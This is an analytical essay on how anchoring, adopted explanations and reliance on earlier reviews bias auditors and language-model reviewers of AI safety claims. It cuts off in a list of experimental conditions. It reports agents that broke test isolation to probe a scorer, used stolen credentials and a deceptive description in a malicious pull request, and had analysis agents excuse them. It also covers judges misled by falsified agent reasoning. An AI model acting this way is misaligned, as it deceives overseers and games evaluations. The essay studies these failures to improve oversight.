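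GPT-6.1 Sol's result is less reassuring than it looks, because a pilot had shown that the model already knew too many of the answers, and a model that knows an answer doesn't need a hint. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Owusu and Feldman that supports this explanation. Models with low confidence remained susceptible to anchors even when their answers were accurate, while models that were confidently wrong could resist them. A reviewer with an unfamiliar set of logs is more like the unconfident model, because it can't have memorised how many questions an unreleased system got right.

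Effect sizes also depend heavily on how researchers set up these experiments. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) shows this with 2,430 versions of an anchoring test on nine models, which varied the system prompt, the anchor's size and presentation, and the treatment of outliers. Such choices can change whether researchers conclude that models anchor at all.

### A number about the document itself

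A developer's figure describes the evidence under review, unlike a number from a slot machine. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) reports the closest experiment to this case. Six models looked for language errors in 123 short passages. A human annotator had found three to seven errors in each passage. Some prompts only asked whether the text had errors. Others stated an exact number of errors, which was correct, two too high or two too low.

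The announced number was four higher in the high version than in the low version. The GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors in the high version, or 82% to 94% of the difference. The counts from two Gemini models changed by 0.2 or less, but these models found too few errors with every prompt, so it is unclear whether they resisted the number or just tended to report few errors. The auditors in the gross-profit experiment moved 85% of the way to the client's figure. These percentages are similar, but the tasks are too different to show whether models anchor more or less than auditors.

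The reported errors changed along with the total. GPT-4o found one genuine error in a passage that had four. When the prompt gave a count of six, it repeated that error and added five unsupported ones, including nonexistent spaces before punctuation. On another passage, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11 reported errors to two when the prompt gave a low number. Selective accessibility predicts that an anchor similarly changes what people take the evidence to be as well as their estimate.

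Obedience could produce the same result, because the prompt told the model that the text had "exactly" a given number of errors and ordered it to find them. Yang acknowledges that the design can't separate obedience from anchoring. The practical consequence for an auditor is similar, since a reviewer told that a log contains three failed runs may return three for either reason. But the remedy could differ, because a model that is merely obeying might count properly if the prompt attributed the number to the developer and asked for a check. The experiment didn't test such a prompt.

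Even a correct error count gave a false impression of skill. In a further test on 83 of the passages, announcing the true count raised the score for matching it by 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the score for finding and correcting the right errors by only 0.04. A reviewer that has seen the developer's total of failed runs can therefore match it almost perfectly and still be wrong about which runs failed.

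### Mechanism and reasoning

Huang and colleagues traced ten questions through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 32 layers, to find where an anchor takes effect. They disrupted the model's internal values, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought back the original answer. The anchor and the words around it mattered mainly before the middle layers, and not much more than the words naming the subject of the question. They concluded that anchoring is shallow, meaning it happens in the early layers.

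Anchoring that arises early can still be hard to remove. Retraining Llama on unanchored answers lowered the share of questions on which it anchored only from 34.7% to 33.3%. Having it set out a standard for its answer before answering lowered the share to 24.7%, but the same method had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

A shift in a model's answer is also weak evidence about the process that produced it. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) measured the probability that six small, older models gave to every whole percentage from 0 to 100. A higher anchor usually raised the expected answer, but the part of the prompt containing the anchor did not always contribute more to that answer. None of this shows that models recall facts that fit the anchor, as auditors seem to, so the case for applying selective accessibility to models depends on their behaviour.

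Experiments disagree about whether reasoning helps. The two reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested were anchored on the smallest shares of questions, but they were also among the largest and most capable of the 11, and size alone might explain the result. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) made a fairer comparison by pairing reasoning models with closely related models, or with the same model with reasoning switched off. The scenarios were managerial decisions, with answers on a scale of 7 or 11 options. All seven models moved their answers towards the anchor, by an average of 16% of the scale's length, or between one and two options. Anchoring was the only one of the six biases tested that clearly ran in the same direction as in humans.

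Having Claude Haiku 4.5 reason for an average of about 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), rather than not at all, did not reduce anchoring. This fits Kennedy's category of data-related biases, which extra effort doesn't correct. But the experiment had only five anchoring scenarios, and a reviewer might use far more than 600 tokens of reasoning on a long file.

### When the judge reads the author's own account

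None of these experiments shows a judge the author's own opinion of the work, as a developer's self-assessment would. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) comes closest. In that study, 21 coding agents had tried to fix 100 software faults, and three judge models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol) had to decide whether each fix worked. The software's own tests determined the correct answers. The judges saw the fix alone, the fix with the agent's closing message, or the fix with a message that the same agent had written about a different fault.

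Reading the agent's message did not detectably increase the judges' acceptance of failed fixes, as it should have if they leaned on the author's account. Acceptance changed by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 percentage points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The data are consistent with an increase of about 3.5 points at most. In the main part of the study, the judges accepted between 40% and 66% of a typical agent's failed fixes without any message, so they were not too strict to be misled.

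This is good evidence that a closing message has little effect on average when the judge is reviewing a short piece of work. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a developer's figure. Submitting a fix already implies that the agent considers it finished, so the message may have given the judges little new information. A reported score of 18% is more specific, and it summarises evidence that a reviewer may not have time to read in full.

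Judges still have trouble with false claims of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five judge models could distinguish agents that had completed a customer-service task from agents that wrongly indicated they had. Given one case of each kind, the best set-up would have ranked them correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges also rated failures that the agent admitted as worse than failures that it presented as successes, which would be expected if they relied on the agent's claims. But they did no better on a second set of tasks in which agents wrote no closing message, so reliance on closing messages can't fully explain their difficulty.

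*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested a numerical anchor, but it was a score left by an earlier judge, not one claimed by the developer. There seems to be no experiment that varies the developer's own claimed score or risk rating and measures the effect on a model's verdict.

### The developer's score on 300 questions

A developer could object that most of this evidence concerns arbitrary numbers, whereas its own figure draws on a good deal of knowledge about the test. A reviewer that ignored the figure would lose useful information.

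The objection is right about the final conclusion. It also means that random-number experiments are a poor guide to how a model would treat a developer's figure. They could understate the risk, because a model that has learned to dismiss obviously irrelevant numbers may still anchor on one that looks authoritative. But the objection doesn't justify using the developer's figure to form the expectation, as the running example shows.

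Suppose the developer reports that its model answered 18% of the 300 weapons questions correctly, below the 25% threshold for extra safeguards. A language-model reviewer reads a random 50 of the transcripts and marks the answers. Nine are clearly right, 35 are clearly wrong, and six are borderline, with a sound method but one step missing. A reviewer that hasn't seen the developer's score accepts the borderline answers and gets 15 out of 50, or 30%. One that has seen it rejects them and gets nine out of 50, or 18%, the same as the developer's figure. Each rejection is defensible, so someone checking the second reviewer's marking would find little to object to.

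A sample of this size has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The first reviewer's 12-point gap is twice that, which is enough reason to investigate. The second reviewer has no gap.

A third reviewer marks the answers without bias, gets 30%, and then treats the developer's 18% as evidence. If it considers the two figures equally reliable, its best single estimate is 24%, halfway between them. That may well be the most accurate of the three. But if the reviewer uses 24% as the expectation, the gap between that and its own result is only 6 points, which looks like sampling noise, and the estimate puts the model just under the threshold. The gross-profit auditors similarly made better estimates on average but did worse audits. The reviewer should first compare 30% with 18%, find out why they differ, and only then decide how far to trust each. The developer also benefits from a low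 score, which is a reason to give its figure less than half the weight.

An auditor can measure how much a reviewer depends on the developer's reported score by having it mark the same 50 transcripts with no score, with the true score of 18%, and with an invented score of 38%, several times each. If its estimates average 22% after the lower score and 32% after the higher one, the anchoring index is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. The index should be zero however informative the developer's score is, because the transcripts are identical and the task is to mark them.

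Pike and colleagues doubted that audit firms could simply require auditors to form expectations before seeing any of the current year's figures. This is easier with a model, because one session can grade transcripts from which the developer's score has been removed, and another can compare the results with that score. The score has to be removed everywhere it appears, which can include a file name, a summary page or the last line of a log.

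## Accepting the developer's explanation of events

A reviewer adopts an account when it accepts the explanation the reviewed party (the developer or the AI system itself) gives of what happened and why, and interprets the rest of the evidence in light of it. A score can be removed from a file with search-and-replace. The developer's explanation is harder to remove because it is reflected throughout the file, from the summary and the notes on the logs to the choice of which runs to include. A transcript also contains the agent's running comments on its own work.

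A developer's explanation, like a reported figure, is often right, so accepting it is a bias only when the reviewer believes it more firmly than the rest of the evidence justifies.

Suppose the developer's previous model answered 31% of the 300 weapons questions correctly and the new one answers 18%. The developer says it removed biology papers from the training data, so the new model knows less. But the new model's search tool crashed in 126 of the 300 runs. In the other 174 runs it got 54 questions right, which is 31%, so it probably knows as much as the old one. A reviewer that has accepted the developer's explanation mistakes an empty answer in the log for missing knowledge.

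At least four errors could lead the reviewer to approve the claim, and the verdict alone doesn't show which one occurred. An experimenter can distinguish them by keeping the logs fixed and changing something else.

| Error | What pulls the reviewer | What the experimenter changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The figure of 18% | The reported figure |
| Adoption of an account | The story about the biology papers | The story, by removing it or substituting another |
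| Sycophancy | The opinion of the person who asked for the review | That person's stated opinion |
| Lost independence | Something the reviewer gains if the claim stands | The reviewer's stake in the answer |

Sycophancy and adoption are hard to separate when the person asking the question also supplies the account of events. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports that models in simulated consultations tended to converge on the patient's misconceptions, and that the weaker models got much worse. The patient both describes the symptoms and asks the question, so a model that agrees to please the patient gives the same answer as one that believes the description. The two should be easier to separate in an outside audit, where the auditor instructs the model and the developer supplies the account.

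### Explanations that auditors inherit

Green (2004), in *Impact of the timing of receipt of an inherited explanation*, studied auditors who received an innocent explanation from management for an unexpected figure. Some received it before they had thought of possible causes themselves, some afterwards, and others never did. Auditors who heard it first thought of more innocent causes. Those who heard it last initially rated it as more likely. Yet the timing had no significant effect on the evidence they looked for, how they evaluated it or the cause they chose. (In the gross-profit experiment by Pike and colleagues, where the client supplied a figure, the order mattered a great deal.)

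Auditors who never heard management's explanation were significantly less likely to choose the cause it named, but they weren't right more often. Most likely, the explanation led some auditors who would have been wrong anyway to choose management's wrong answer instead of another one. This shift wouldn't show up in a count of correct answers, but it matters to anyone relying on the audit because mistakes in the client's favour don't cancel out over many files the way random mistakes partly do.

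Explanations can also influence an auditor who has found a misstatement and is unsure only of the motive. Hamilton, Smith and Carlisle (2024), in *Explaining Away Intentional Misstatements*, distinguish excuses, which make the conduct look unintentional ("I forgot"), from justifications, which make it look appropriate. Managers in their experiments used excuses to cover fraud by omission, and excuses lowered auditors' scepticism, particularly when the manager had left something out. A developer whose log lacks the failed runs could easily say it forgot to include them.

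The most useful study for AI reviews is Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, which interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about estimates such as the fair value of an asset. The auditors overwhelmingly chose to verify management's estimate piece by piece, although the standards allowed other approaches. The problems they described included failing to notice that the estimate conflicted with other company data or with conditions outside the company.

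The same procedure would fail on the weapons test. A reviewer could confirm that the developer had a list of biology papers and removed them before training began, but that wouldn't show that the removal lowered the score. To find the crash, the reviewer has to set aside the developer's explanation and check how the model scored in the runs where everything worked.

Griffith and colleagues trace the habit to standards and firm policies that emphasise verifying management's model, and to the division of knowledge between auditors and the specialists they consult, rather than to bad faith. According to the PCAOB's *Audit Focus*, testing the company's own process is one of the approaches the American standard permits. Interviews can't show how often the habit leads to a wrong opinion, but they suggest a cause that has little to do with fees, since an auditor who follows the manual carefully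 could make the same mistake.

### When the auditor wants a particular answer

Fees and careers matter more in motivated reasoning, which starts from a preferred conclusion and finds reasons for it. Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, asked experienced auditors whether a client could use an aggressive reporting method, meaning one that flatters its accounts. The answer depended on whether anyone could "reasonably estimate" a certain amount. The relevant accounting standard varied, so that a yes would justify the aggressive method for some auditors and the conservative one for others. Hackenbrack and Nelson also varied engagement risk, roughly the danger that working for the client would hurt the audit firm.

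Auditors allowed the aggressive method at moderate risk and required the conservative method at high risk. In both cases they interpreted the standard to support their choice, so their reading of two ordinary words depended on which result suited them. A general tendency to say yes can't explain this, because answering yes led to opposite outcomes under the two standards.

An auditor's stake can also come from sympathy with the client. According to Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma*, Christopher Koch and Steven Salterio gave 144 German auditors a case with errors and disputed judgments. Auditors who identified more with the client proposed smaller corrections, and so did those whom the client explicitly pressed to waive them. Auditors who felt that the pressure threatened their professional self-image proposed larger ones. Salterio says he has never met an auditor who wants a bribe,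 but has "met a lot of auditors who really identify with client management."

*The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* draws the strongest conclusion from this kind of research, arguing that auditors cannot be impartial under existing US institutional arrangements. A reviewer with no client and no career would solve the problem only if those arrangements were its sole cause. In July 2026, an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gave investigators a reason to rely on such a reviewer.

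### Thirteen hundred transcripts

OpenAI gave thousands of agents a cybersecurity test and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out what the agents had done and why.

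METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long. Even if the transcripts averaged one million tokens, a person reading 300 words a minute would need about 27 years of full-time work to read them all. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed further agents and together produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The human investigators checked what they could, but the excerpts were hard to interpret out of context, and METR acknowledges that it had to defer to the analysis agents to a substantial extent.

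The analysis agents made some ordinary errors. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. But METR also noticed that the analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, without questioning it. METR worries that its own anecdotes may therefore be too charitable about the observed agents' deceptions, or make their teamwork look more impressive than it was.

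In one anecdote, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious pull request (a proposed change that a project's owners can accept or reject) to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote this up didn't clearly state that the conduct was malicious and deceptive, and METR calls the write-up substantially misleading.

METR then had a second analysis agent review the episode. It replied that the first might have overstated the problem, since the agent under review had approval from the message board and, as far as that agent knew, might have had the project owner's approval too.

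In Hamilton and colleagues' terms, the reviewer had offered a justification (others approved) and something close to an excuse (the agent may not have known better). Neither changes what happened. The board consisted of other agents in the same scheme, so its approval did little to justify the agent's actions. The reviewer was only guessing that the agent might have believed it had the owner's approval, and that guess is hard to reconcile with the stolen credentials and false description. Both reasons make sense only if one accepts the agent's account, in which the board is an authority and the question is whether the agent followed the rules it recognised.

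METR didn't see either analysis agent lie outright and has no specific evidence that either meant to downplay the episode. It couldn't rule out deception in general, partly because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents involved ran on that model, and nearly all the others ran on an unreleased one.

METR got somewhat better results by adjusting its instructions during the investigation, but it believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. It also says that an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

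This is good evidence that a capable model accepts the explanations it is given in real work, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. METR doesn't report what share of the summaries favored the agent's account, or compare them with summaries from analysis agents that saw the same actions but not the reasoning.

### Judges that read an agent's reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) makes that comparison for simpler tasks. The researchers collected 800 records of agents using websites, each with screenshots, actions and the agent's stated reasoning at every step. They rewrote only the reasoning, then asked nine judge models whether the agent had completed its task. In one record, an agent that was supposed to book a hotel from 30 March clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected the error when it was given the original reasoning. When the reasoning was rewritten to state that the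 agent had selected 30 March, the same model judged the task a success, even though the recorded click was unchanged.

The main measure is the false positive rate, the share of failed tasks that a judge accepts as successes. False claims of progress raised it by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Changes of style that added no claims, such as a more confident tone, typically raised it by 5 to 10 points. The rate rose by fewer points for stronger judges, but a rise of 7.5 points for OpenAI's o4-mini was a 117% increase, from about 6% to about 14%. Judges with similar accuracy on the original records differed widely in how much the false reasoning affected their verdicts.

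In Li's experiment, by contrast, an agent's closing message had no detectable effect on judges of software fixes. Li used messages that agents had actually written, each accompanying a short piece of code. *Gaming the Judge* altered the agent's reasoning at every step of a longer record, alongside screenshots that the judge had to interpret. An agent's account may have more influence when it is detailed and the evidence is laborious to check, as is also the case with METR's transcripts.

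An agent can produce misleading reasoning without an outside editor. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to prefer certain answers, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. One version learned to choose safe options but had to follow principles favouring risk, and another the reverse. As training went on, both increasingly ignored the principles and wrote reasoning that twisted them to fit the answers they had learned to give. The auditors in Hackenbrack and Nelson's experiment interpreted "reasonably estimated" in much the same way, but their preference came from a client rather than from training.

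Howe and Carroll then had an untrained copy of Llama check whether the answers followed the principles. In a growing number of cases, it correctly flagged a violation when given only the answer but approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. A more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most two of about 60 cases.

Flash-Lite's result is not very reassuring, because GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable and still sided with the agents it read about. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Flash-Lite compared a short answer with explicit principles, whereas METR's analysis agents had to work out what had happened from enormous transcripts before they could judge it.

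### A client's story with and without documents

Wang's experiment on pressure in auditing also measured how models treat management's explanation before anyone challenges them. In each of the twelve settings, the model assessed six cases, covering three accounting estimates, each with a larger and a smaller shortfall. The model saw management's explanation either alone or with three documents from management: a signed agreement, a schedule of later events and an approval memo. On Wang's scale, 0 is management's figure and 100 is the middle of the audit team's expected range.

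With only the developer's explanation, every GPT-6 setting averaged 100, and the others averaged between 83 and 97. When the supporting documents were included, the average fell to 30 for GPT-6 Astra and 44 for Claude Opus 5.5, but only to 87 for Claude Haiku 5.5. So the models gave the explanation little or no weight without documents and quite a lot with them, as auditing standards recommend.

The first result may be less impressive than it looks, because the prompt also contained the audit team's expected range. The models had two accounts to choose from and may have just adopted the team's. Wang did not test a prompt without the range. The second result is also hard to grade because the cases have no correct answer, so we can't tell whether Astra conceded too much or Haiku too little.

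Wang then challenged each estimate without new evidence, in 9,050 trials. In nine of the twelve settings, the partner's challenge moved estimates significantly more than a neutral request to confirm them did. The effect ranged from 1.4 points of the gap for Astra, indistinguishable from zero, to 66.9 for Gemma with reasoning on. A colleague's challenge had a significant effect in seven settings, or three after correcting for multiple tests. Adding a career hint, instead of an irrelevant remark of the same length, reduced movement by 5.8 points on average. It also made the models 41 percentage points more likely to escalate the matter and 59 points more likely to name a threat to independence.

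When the client's finance chief called an estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never lowered it, while Haiku did in about a third of trials and Qwen in about a quarter. But the finance chief gave no reasons, and Wang points out that the models may not resist a challenge backed by an argument. Their resistance may not hold outside auditing either. Wang cites an experiment by Balakavi in which a model assessing sales leads was given records that conflicted with the word of a sales representative who had a stake in the outcome, and it followed the representative in nearly every case. The auditor role may itself have prompted the other models' suspicion of the client.

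The same review of earlier work reports mixed findings on sycophancy. Larger models and those trained to reason are less likely to give in to repeated pushback. Reasoning reduces sycophancy in final answers but can also disguise it with flawed justifications. Suppressing sycophancy may also make a model fail to revise its answers when given real evidence.

### Whose name is on the file

A reviewer might also accept an explanation because of who gives it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model rated every statement ten times, once with no source and nine times with a different claimed author each time, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

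When the statements had no stated source, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of the model that wrote them and the model that rated them. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, and the largest drop was 6.2 percentage points, in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more when the statements were attributed to a Chinese author.

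DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the stated author was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, which shows that it was judging whether the statement suited the speaker and not simply marking down an unreliable source. A reviewer that did the same with a safety claim might accept a careful-sounding explanation from a laboratory with a careful reputation because it would expect such a laboratory to say that.

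This extrapolates far beyond the experiment, which used opinions rather than facts and models that are now old. But the experiment shows that a label can move a verdict in a direction few people would have guessed, so an auditor would have to test how a developer's name affects the particular model in use.

### Without fees or careers

The METR case separates the motives unusually well, because only the people involved had an obvious stake. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. It stands by its conclusions, but says its judgment calls in drafting and redaction were affected by concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. GPT-5.6 Sol had no such relationship to protect, and it still sided with the agents.

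Sycophancy in the strict sense doesn't explain this well either. The analysis agents worked for METR, which was looking for misconduct, so sycophancy would more likely have led them to exaggerate it. Something in the transcripts or in the model's training probably drew them towards the other side.

The simpler explanation lies in the transcripts. The agent under review wrote nearly all the commentary, in plain language and with a reason for each step, while its actions were technical and hard to follow. The file contained no account from Hugging Face. An auditor reading management's memo about a disputed estimate is in a similar position, and so is a judge reading confident reasoning beside an ambiguous screenshot.

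Instructions could also lead a language model to repeat auditors' habit of verifying the pieces of management's model. A reviewer told to check whether the logs support the developer's explanation will look for logs that support it. A reviewer told to list what could have lowered the score and check each possibility has at least some chance of finding the crash.

Fees give auditors a reason to favor their clients, and training could give a model a similar preference. Howe and Carroll showed this effect of training in the model that writes the reasoning, but nobody has shown it in the reviewer. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This was offered as a possible explanation for the attack, but such training might also make a model lenient when it reviews other agents' work.

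GPT-5.6 Sol may also have favoured its own model, which produced some of the transcripts it reviewed. Germani and Spitale found no general favouritism of this kind. Three of their four models agreed slightly less with statements labelled as their own. But a model might find its own style of reasoning convincing even without a label, and METR didn't repeat the analysis with another company's model.

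Removing an agent's reasoning from the file would keep the auditor from adopting the agent's explanation, but it would also remove useful evidence. METR needed that reasoning to find out why the agents attacked, and *Gaming the Judge* found that measures that made judges harder to fool often made them miss real successes. An auditor could instead have one session reconstruct events from the actions and outputs alone, then give that reconstruction and the agent's reasoning to a second session. In the pull-request case, the reconstruction would show the stolen credentials and the false description, and the second session would have to explain how the board's approval changed either.

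## Relying on the previous review

By the second year of an audit, the file also contains last year's review, which neither the developer nor its model wrote. It deserves more trust than the developer's explanation because its author examined the evidence and had less stake in the conclusion. That also makes it easier to trust too much. Prior-period reliance means giving an earlier review's conclusion more weight than its value as evidence justifies. Auditors call this habit "same as last year", or SALY.

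Suppose last year's reviewer of the weapons test rated the risk of faulty test equipment as low, and was right. This year the search tool crashed in 126 of the 300 runs. A reviewer who reuses the "low" rating has no reason to open the crash logs, and without them the score of 18% looks like a real loss of knowledge.

### When an earlier review should count

Auditing standards allow auditors to use earlier work. The PCAOB tells a new auditor to ask the client for permission to read the previous auditor's workpapers. An old review can show where the problems were and what the figures were before any changes. The new reviewer can also count the old verdict towards this year's conclusion, but should count it only once.

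It is easy to count the previous review twice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems have a serious defect, and a reviewer misses 30% of defective systems and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The first review passes 30 defective systems and 810 sound ones, so a system with one clean verdict has a 3.6% chance of a defect (30 ÷ 840). If a second reviewer with the same error rates examines those 840 from scratch, 9 defective and 729 sound systems pass again, and the chance of a defect falls to 1.2% (9 ÷ 738).

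Now suppose the second reviewer copies the first verdict half the time. It passes 15 of the 30 defective systems by copying and 30% of the other 15 by mistake, for a total of 19.5. It passes 405 of the sound systems by copying and 90% of the other 405 on their merits, for a total of 769.5. The chance of a defect is then 19.5 ÷ 789, or 2.5%. A regulator who assumes the two verdicts are independent will believe the risk is half the actual figure. If the second reviewer always copies, the second review adds no information and the risk stays at 3.6%.

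Relying on the first verdict can still make the second reviewer right more often, because a system that has already passed is less likely to be defective. But the second verdict then includes the first, so a reader who combines the two counts the first twice. The second reviewer can prevent this by reporting what this year's evidence shows on its own before taking the first verdict into account.

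The 1.2% also assumes that reviewers who never see each other's work make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both are language models.

### Last year's ratings in this year's form

Wright (1988), in *The impact of prior working papers on auditor evidential planning judgments*, studied how old workpapers affect what evidence auditors plan to collect. Callahan Hill (2001), in *Planned audit hours*, lists Wright's study among several that suggest auditors anchor on the previous year's plan.

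Callahan Hill's own experiment found no habit of repeating the previous year's plan. When asked to be efficient, auditors planned significantly fewer hours than the client's audit had taken the year before. This shows that auditors can depart from last year's plan when given a reason, but not that they would notice a change in the client by themselves. They also cut the hours in cases that highlighted a material error from the previous year, which is hard to call better judgment than repeating the old plan.

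The design of a form can be enough to make auditors rely on the previous review. When auditors assess a client's risks, they rate a list of factors, such as how complicated its revenue is, and give evidence for each rating. Some firms start the year with a blank form. Others fill it with last year's ratings and evidence, which stand unless the auditor changes them. Bonner, Majors and Ritter (2018), in *Prepopulating Audit Workpapers with Prior Year Assessments*, found that auditors with prefilled forms were less accurate about risks that had changed, because they were more likely to keep the old ratings and worked faster. The effect was smaller, but still present, among auditors with a stronger preference for accuracy. Prefilled forms are common. Of the auditors in the experiment, 22% had worked only with prefilled forms and another 50% had used both kinds.

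*Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy* (Bonner and Majors, 2025) repeated the experiment with 111 junior auditors. The two groups differed only in whether last year's ratings were already in the boxes. All of the auditors could open those ratings in a separate file, so both groups had the same information. Of the 19 risks, eight had risen, six had fallen and five had stayed the same. About half of the auditors also received an instruction from their firm to focus on whether each risk had risen, fallen or stayed the same, rather than on its exact rating.

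| Form | Changed risks rated correctly (of 14) | Unchanged risks rated correctly (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled | 7.39 | 4.57 |
| Blank | 9.82 | 3.14 |
| Prefilled, with the instruction | 9.26 | 4.48 |
| Blank, with the instruction | 10.11 | 3.89 |

Without the instruction, auditors with prefilled forms caught only about half of the changes. Those with blank forms caught 70%, but they also altered more than a third of the ratings that should have stayed the same. If these rates held for other clients, the prefilled form would produce more correct ratings overall whenever fewer than about 62% of the risks had changed. Many clients are probably that stable from year to year, so "same as last year" is often a good guess. But that guess is wrong for the risks that have changed, and an auditor who misses an increase in risk does too little testing where something new has happened.

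Bonner and Majors suggest three reasons why auditors might leave a wrong prefilled rating in place when they are free to change it: the firm seems to endorse it, people regret a wrong choice less when they made it by doing nothing, and leaving it is less work. Their data give some support to the first and third explanations. Prefilling did the most harm among auditors who thought it acceptable to keep the old rating when unsure, and among those who cared less about accuracy. Answers to their questions about regret gave no support to the second explanation.

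A general reminder not to rely on previous audits failed in the 2018 experiment. With the newer, more specific instruction, the gap between the two forms on changed risks was 0.85 instead of 2.43, and was no longer statistically significant. However, the evidence that the instruction itself narrowed the gap was marginal, so a replication would be useful.

The apparent endorsement is a better reason to expect the same reliance from a language model than regret or saved effort, which are poor reasons. If the form already has "low" in the field, the model could easily treat the word as part of its instructions. An auditor can avoid that risk by leaving the field blank and supplying last year's form separately.

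### An earlier opinion and a good track record

An earlier opinion on a company's accounts can also influence an auditor's final opinion. Muñoz-Izquierdo, Camacho-Miñano and colleagues (2024), in *Is auditor financial decision-making affected by prior audit report information?*, gave 175 auditors with less than a year's experience the accounts of a fictional manufacturer. Some got accounts that showed a company clearly in trouble, and others got ambiguous accounts. The auditors saw either no earlier opinion, a clean one, a clean one with a paragraph drawing attention to some matter, or a going-concern opinion, which warns that the company may not survive.

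When the accounts were ambiguous, 72% of auditors who had seen a clean earlier opinion gave a positive opinion themselves, compared with 29% of those who had seen a going-concern opinion and 63% of those who had seen no earlier opinion. The going-concern opinion therefore had a larger effect than the clean one. When the company was clearly in trouble, the differences were smaller and not statistically significant.

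Muñoz-Izquierdo and colleagues hold that the earlier opinion should be irrelevant. That seems too strict, since last year's auditor may have seen problems that a short summary of the accounts leaves out. Some of the 43-point gap may therefore be reasonable, but the experiment can't show how much. The auditors also spent less than a minute, on average, on each financial statement, which left them little to go on besides the earlier opinion. In a real audit, they would read the accounts more closely.

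A second experiment, with 83 auditors, gives only weak evidence that experience protects against the effect, because only two senior auditors saw a going-concern opinion. Fifteen of the 17 junior auditors who saw one either repeated it or qualified the accounts for another reason, while neither senior did.

Earlier evidence can also make auditors more careful. In *Anchor and adjustment heuristic effect on audit judgement*, Presutti (1995) asked auditors to estimate how often a client's controls had failed, using the error rate in this year's sample. Adding last year's test results made them less confident that the sample represented an acceptable error rate overall, so they anchored on it less. A reviewer can compare two sets of test results, but has less to compare when the previous review gives only a verdict.

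Auditors can use a client's history well at one step and badly at the next. Bhattacharjee, Moreno and Wright tested this with 63 senior auditors in *The Impact of Prior Estimate Accuracy and Evidence Strength on Auditors’ Scrutiny*. The client valued an investment with no market price by forecasting its income and applying a discount rate. A lower rate gives a higher value. Management wanted to use 11% and cited three other companies in support. The company most similar to the investment used 14.5%, a less similar one used 10.5%, and one that hardly resembled it used 9%. Half of the auditors learned that management's valuations of other investments had proved accurate in earlier years. The rest learned that management had had to write those investments down.

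Auditors who knew about the write-downs planned to scrutinise management's inputs more closely, as they should. Standards require auditors to compare past estimates with what happened, partly to detect this kind of optimism. But the history also changed how they interpreted the evidence. Auditors who knew that the earlier valuations had been accurate rated the third company as a more reasonable comparison, at 3.45 out of 7 compared with 2.30, and chose discount rates that averaged 12.38% compared with 14.03%. The lower rate raised the client's reported gain from about $3.7 million to $6.7 million.

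Bhattacharjee and colleagues also asked ten audit partners to value the investment without any history. Every partner chose at least 14%, and the average was 14.7%. The seniors who knew about the write-downs came close to that, so the good record was probably what misled people. (The Spanish juniors leaned mostly on bad news, so bad news can mislead too.) When the partners then learned the history, all ten said that it didn't change their view of the comparisons. But they had already committed to an answer, and it is easier to call a fact irrelevant after doing so than to read the evidence as if one had never heard it.

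If a developer's last three safety claims held up, a reviewer may be justified in checking the fourth less closely. But an empty answer in a log means the same thing whatever the developer's record, and a reviewer who finds one should look for a crash.

### A failing score from an earlier round

Systems built around language models often show them earlier verdicts. In a common setup, one model writes a draft, a judge scores it, the first model revises, and the judge scores the new version with the old score still in its prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tests whether the old score affects the new one.

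The researchers, who work at the messaging company Infobip, had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of decent but unexceptional quality, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight other models scored the texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Each model scored each text under three conditions:

- The prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria.
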